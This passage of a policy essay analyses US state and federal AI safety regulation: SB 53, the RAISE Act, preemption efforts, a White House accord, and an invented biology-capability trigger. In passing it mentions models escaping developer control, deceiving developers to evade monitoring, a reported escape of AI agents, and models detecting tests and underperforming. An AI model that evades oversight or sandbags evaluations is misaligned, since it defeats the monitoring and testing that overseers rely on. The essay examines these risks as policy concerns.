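The legislature followed much of this advice in SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after his veto. *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, notes that earlier proposals had included a "kill switch" and compulsory audits. One draft delayed the audits until 2030 so that an industry of AI auditors could develop, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but the final law dropped the audit requirement.

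New York's RAISE Act had a similar history. The version legislators passed in 2025 would have barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul rewrote it to resemble California's law and signed the final text in March 2026.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | RAISE Act (in force from January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
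| Models covered | Trained with over 10^26 operations, at a cost above $100 million | Trained with over 10^26 operations | Same as SB 53 |
| Who has the heaviest duties | All developers of such models | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Same as SB 53 |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Compulsory outside audits | Yes | No | No |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No | No |
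| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

*California SB 53* (2025), the policy archive AGORA's copy of the law, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must have helped someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committed a serious crime such as a cyberattack without human supervision, or escaped its developer's control. Large developers must publish a plan that explains how they decide whether a model poses such a risk and what they will do about it. When they release a model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. Every three months they must also send the state's emergency office a summary of the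 risks from models they use internally. The EU's law mostly leaves risks from internal use unaddressed.

The duty to report incidents is narrower than it looks. A loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. An AI system that broke into another company's computers and caused modest damage would probably count only if it had deceived its developer to evade monitoring, in a way that clearly increased the risk of catastrophe. The law is meant to collect early warnings like the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026, but some incidents of this kind might not qualify.

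California's penalties are small. A company with $20 billion in revenue would risk $1 million for a violation there, compared with up to $600 million under the EU's AI Act. The state's penalty clause doesn't apply to developers with revenue below $500 million, though they still have to report incidents and publish basic facts about their models. A start-up could therefore raise billions of dollars and train an enormous model without facing these penalties, because it hasn't sold anything yet.

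SB 53 also repeats part of SB 1047's mistake. By the usual formula, training DeepSeek's base model took about 3 × 10^24 operations, roughly a thirtieth of California's threshold. From 2027 a state department must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them. Winter and Bullock would let a regulator change such numbers. They accept that this makes the rules less democratic, and that the $100 million figure in SB 1047 probably reassured small companies. The power may also go unused, since the European Commission has had it for two years without changing its threshold.

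New York's RAISE Act goes further than California's law by creating a new office. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the office will sit within the state's financial regulator and review companies' reports, and the regulator can write further rules. Large developers must register, renew every two years and share the office's costs. Those that fail to register or pay can be fined $1,000 a day. Unlike California's law, the act does not protect whistleblowers.

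### How a trigger would work

Under both state laws, companies set their own danger thresholds and choose their own responses. The state can punish a company for ignoring its published plan, which gives the company a reason to make the plan vague. With a legal trigger, the state sets the threshold and the response. Winter and Bullock recommend such conditional rules but don't work one out in detail, so the following example is invented.

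Suppose legislators worry that AI will help people without training in biology to make a dangerous virus. They write a stricter rule that applies only if a model gives such help, and CAISI has to test for this before a company releases a new model. CAISI recruits volunteers with no biology training and divides them at random into two groups. Both attempt harmless laboratory tasks that need the same skills as making a virus. One group may use the internet, and the other may also use the model with its safety filters turned off. If the share of people who succeed is at least ten percentage points higher in the group with the model, the stricter rule applies.

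Within a week, the company must restrict the model's biology functions to laboratories that the government has checked, and meet a higher standard for protecting the model against theft. It may ask for a different team to repeat the test once. If a later test with the safety filters on shows a gain of less than five points, the company may offer those functions to everyone again.

The size of the test matters a great deal. Suppose one person in ten succeeds with the internet alone. A harmless model leaves that figure unchanged, and a dangerous one raises it to three in ten:

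| Volunteers in each group | Chance that a harmless model sets off the trigger | Chance that a dangerous model does not |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 21% | 15% |
| 200 | less than 0.1% | 0.4% |

A government that used too few volunteers would restrict a fifth of harmless models and miss about one in seven dangerous ones. Spending on capacity is clearly worthwhile here, because 400 volunteers cost very little compared with either mistake.

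With a trigger, nobody has to forecast whether or when AI will acquire this ability. If it never does, the rule requires only testing. A trigger also deals with the political problem that expertise alone can't solve, because legislators agree on the response before any particular company stands to lose from it, and their later inaction can't block it. Triggers resemble the levels of containment at Asilomar, which could be raised or lowered in light of experiments.

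But a trigger covers only the harms that somebody has thought of in advance. A model might also detect that it is being tested and perform below its ability. Testing takes time too, and between two tests a company could go from a model that barely helps to one that helps a great deal. A speed limit that the regulator adjusts as it learns would restrain such a jump, but it would restrict companies all the time, whereas a trigger restricts them only once the evidence appears.

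### Federal policy in December 2026

The federal government has no such law, and for much of the past two years it has tried to stop states from having their own. In mid-2025 Congress considered banning enforcement of state AI laws for ten years, later cut to five, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Republicans tried again that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). In December President Trump signed an executive order that threatened to sue states over laws he considered excessive.

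In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a more balanced draft. It would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and a safety group complained that it did too little about advanced AI. In exchange for the override, the largest developers would face audits twice a year, but House Democrats rejected the draft within hours (Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). By September members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis's *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026). Democrats will control both chambers from January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks this could bring a federal standard,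 but not an end to differing state laws.

Supporters of an override fear that companies will face fifty sets of rules. According to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026), White House adviser David Sacks said that winning the AI race required clearing "bureaucratic hurdles" put up by state legislatures. The risk of conflicting rules for the most advanced models is small so far, because New York largely copied California's law. Both states also let their regulators accept federal incident reports in place of state ones, if Washington ever requires them. California's SB 53 itself overrides local rules by barring cities from regulating how developers of these models manage catastrophic risk.

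A long override of state rules requires considerable confidence in AI's trajectory, although its supporters present it as the modest choice. Congress would be betting that for five or ten years any state rule would be worse than none. The override would also be hard to reverse, since Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023. Winter and Bullock say that the federal government has never overridden state rules for a new technology without first deciding how it would regulate that technology. They propose replacing state disclosure rules with federal ones in a single bill. The June draft comes closer to this proposal than the moratorium did.

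For now the administration relies on voluntary agreements. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models and directed agencies to work with companies on finding and fixing software flaws. The framework is confidential, and in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked the president to publish it.

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the president's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control they promised. The companies agreed to monitor what their models can do and stop them from hacking other systems, have an internal team check these controls, hire an outside auditor to check them again, and have independent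 board members oversee all of it. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start". The accord mentions that laws might follow.

In early December the White House announced dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

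| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The companies will therefore hire auditors a month before they have to settle the standards. Each company writes its own standards, and the auditors have no binding deadline for finishing their work. The accord's terms are more demanding than those of California's law, but nobody can enforce them. Winter and Bullock had warned about such agreements in April, arguing that an industry group may write better standards than a government could but can't make a company obey them once billions of dollars are at stake.

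Few of these measures steer AI yet:

| Measure | Effect |
|---|---|
| State disclosure and incident reports | Gather information, though companies must also follow their own plans |
| Whistleblower protection | Gathers information |
| Federal review of new models | Gathers information from companies that agree to it |
| Auditors and board committees under the accord | Gather information, mainly for the company itself |
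| Internal controls under the accord | Steer, if companies keep their promise |
| A trigger such as the one for biology | Gathers information until a model crosses the line, then steers |
| Federal override of state laws | Steers, by preventing states from restricting AI |

Preparing and regulating overlap, because disclosure laws can change how companies behave. A company that has to publish its safety tests may run better ones, but it may also avoid tests whose results would embarrass it.

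### New powers and who controls them

Critics doubt that a government would stop at gathering information. They expect officials with a large staff and new powers to look for ways to use them. Winter and Bullock concede that regulators given hammers might "hallucinate nails", but answer that elected politicians can supervise the agencies and that powers to collect reports and run tests are hard to abuse.

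This objection is weak against an agency that can only require tests, but strong against one that can shut down an industry. In the internet example, capacity that raised the chance of a timely response from 20% to 80% had a net value of 5.8. Suppose it also tempts officials to impose a rule that causes a loss of 10 when no harm is coming. There is an 85% chance that no harm is coming, so the temptation cancels the benefit only if officials give in to it about 68% of the time. If they could impose a ban that causes a loss of 70, giving in 10% of the time would be enough to cancel it.

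Winter and Bullock seem to agree, since they deliberately left wider emergency powers off their list. They cite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, where they think the government abused powers meant for wartime and for use against foreign adversaries to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation. They admit that officials might need the same powers in a real emergency.

John Cochrane, an economist at the Hoover Institution, worries most about approval before release, because he thinks it invites censorship. A language model answers questions about politics, history and religion, and an official who can delay its release can influence those answers without ordering the company to change them. She can ask for more tests, and a company losing money every week will try to give her the answers it thinks she wants. Because she hasn't formally forbidden anything, a court would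 have little to review.

That is a strong argument against general licensing, which Winter and Bullock also oppose. It is much weaker against SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which require companies to publish documents but not to get them approved. A trigger comes close to requiring approval, so legislators would have to limit it to named dangers, publish the test and set a deadline after which the company may release the model anyway. The confidential federal framework may be the bigger risk now. Companies take part voluntarily, but one that depends on government contracts might be afraid to refuse, and outsiders can't see what officials ask for.

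Regulatory capture is already visible in the history of the state laws. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes the governor's proposal as a complete rewrite of New York's RAISE Act and repeats the complaint that it served powerful AI developers. The rewrite cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). In California, Anthropic supported SB 53, while two industry associations opposed it and several others wanted changes, according to the California State Assembly.

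A company may support a law because it believes in it, because it already does what the law requires, or because its rivals don't. The usual worry is that compliance costs much the same for every company and so favours large ones. A cost of $5 million a year would be 1% of revenue for a company earning $500 million and 0.01% for one earning $50 billion. The revenue threshold spares the smallest companies most of this cost, so these laws do little to protect leading companies from competition by start-ups. It seems more likely that the leading companies have used their influence to keep the rules mild.

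Some measures that help governments understand AI also increase the risk of regulatory capture. New York's office will be funded by fees from the companies it oversees, and under the accord each company chooses its own auditor. Britain treats hiring researchers from leading AI companies as a measure of its testing institute's success. These researchers know the most about the technology, but some will hope to return to jobs that pay several times as much. A government could reduce the risk by assigning auditors itself and making former officials wait before joining a company they tested, though the waiting period would make hiring even harder.

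The International Center for Law & Economics objects more broadly. It argues that officials at every level know too little to regulate AI, and predicts that even if they knew enough, politics would gradually turn limited oversight into extensive control. Officials' lack of knowledge is a poor argument against disclosure laws, because it gives them a good reason to ask for information. The evidence for the prediction about politics is mixed. Europe tightened its rules for modified crops after a decade, but the NIH loosened its rules for genetic engineering. California and New York both ended up with milder AI laws than the ones their legislators first passed, but that is little evidence of what they will do after the first serious accident.

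### The years it takes to prepare

Legislators often act quickly after an accident, which is also the main reason to prepare. Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 2001. The government later used one section of it to collect records of most Americans' phone calls, and Congress didn't end that until 2015. A legislature that has to act within weeks will use whatever drafts and experts it has. If it has neither, it will probably choose something simple and broad, such as a ban, and the people best able to explain the technology will all work for the companies developing it.

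Governments can't make up for lost time with money alone. They need people with the right skills and security clearances, secure computers for testing models, and legal authority to inspect those models. The EU's unit for evaluating models was still small two years after the AI Act entered into force. In 2025, California's drafters thought there wouldn't be enough AI auditors until 2030. The White House accord gives its six companies three months to each find an auditor. They need far fewer auditors than all of California's developers would, but the first audits may still be superficial.

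Lead times also weaken the case for Winter and Bullock's plan if AI is moving very fast. If Amodei is right that a dangerous group of agents could appear within a year, a testing agency that needs three years to become competent will be too late. A government that believed this would have to borrow experts from companies and universities at once, and might have to impose restrictions it did not yet fully understand. The plan suits people who think transformative AI is several years away, or who are unsure and want to be ready if it is.

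*Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter* reaches nearly the same position. McAfee objects to the economists' call to steer AI and proposes building the ability to respond quickly instead. He invokes permissionless innovation, which Winter and Bullock think is inadequate for AI, but says AI doesn't "yet" require governments to abandon that approach. All three expect very powerful AI, distrust rules based on forecasts and want governments ready to act.

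They differ mainly over compulsion. McAfee's letter names no measures, and he might object to forcing companies to report to the government. But officials can't respond quickly to a danger in an unreleased model if they don't know about it, so his proposal needs some way for them to find out. A legal duty would be unnecessary if companies always volunteered the information, but they often have understandable reasons to withhold it, as Anthropic did with much of the evidence in METR's assessment.

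Winter and Bullock assume that AI will inevitably need government oversight, while McAfee thinks existing institutions may be enough without the new capacity. If he is right, a government that followed Winter and Bullock's plan would have paid for some testers it didn't need and collected a few hundred reports that required no action.
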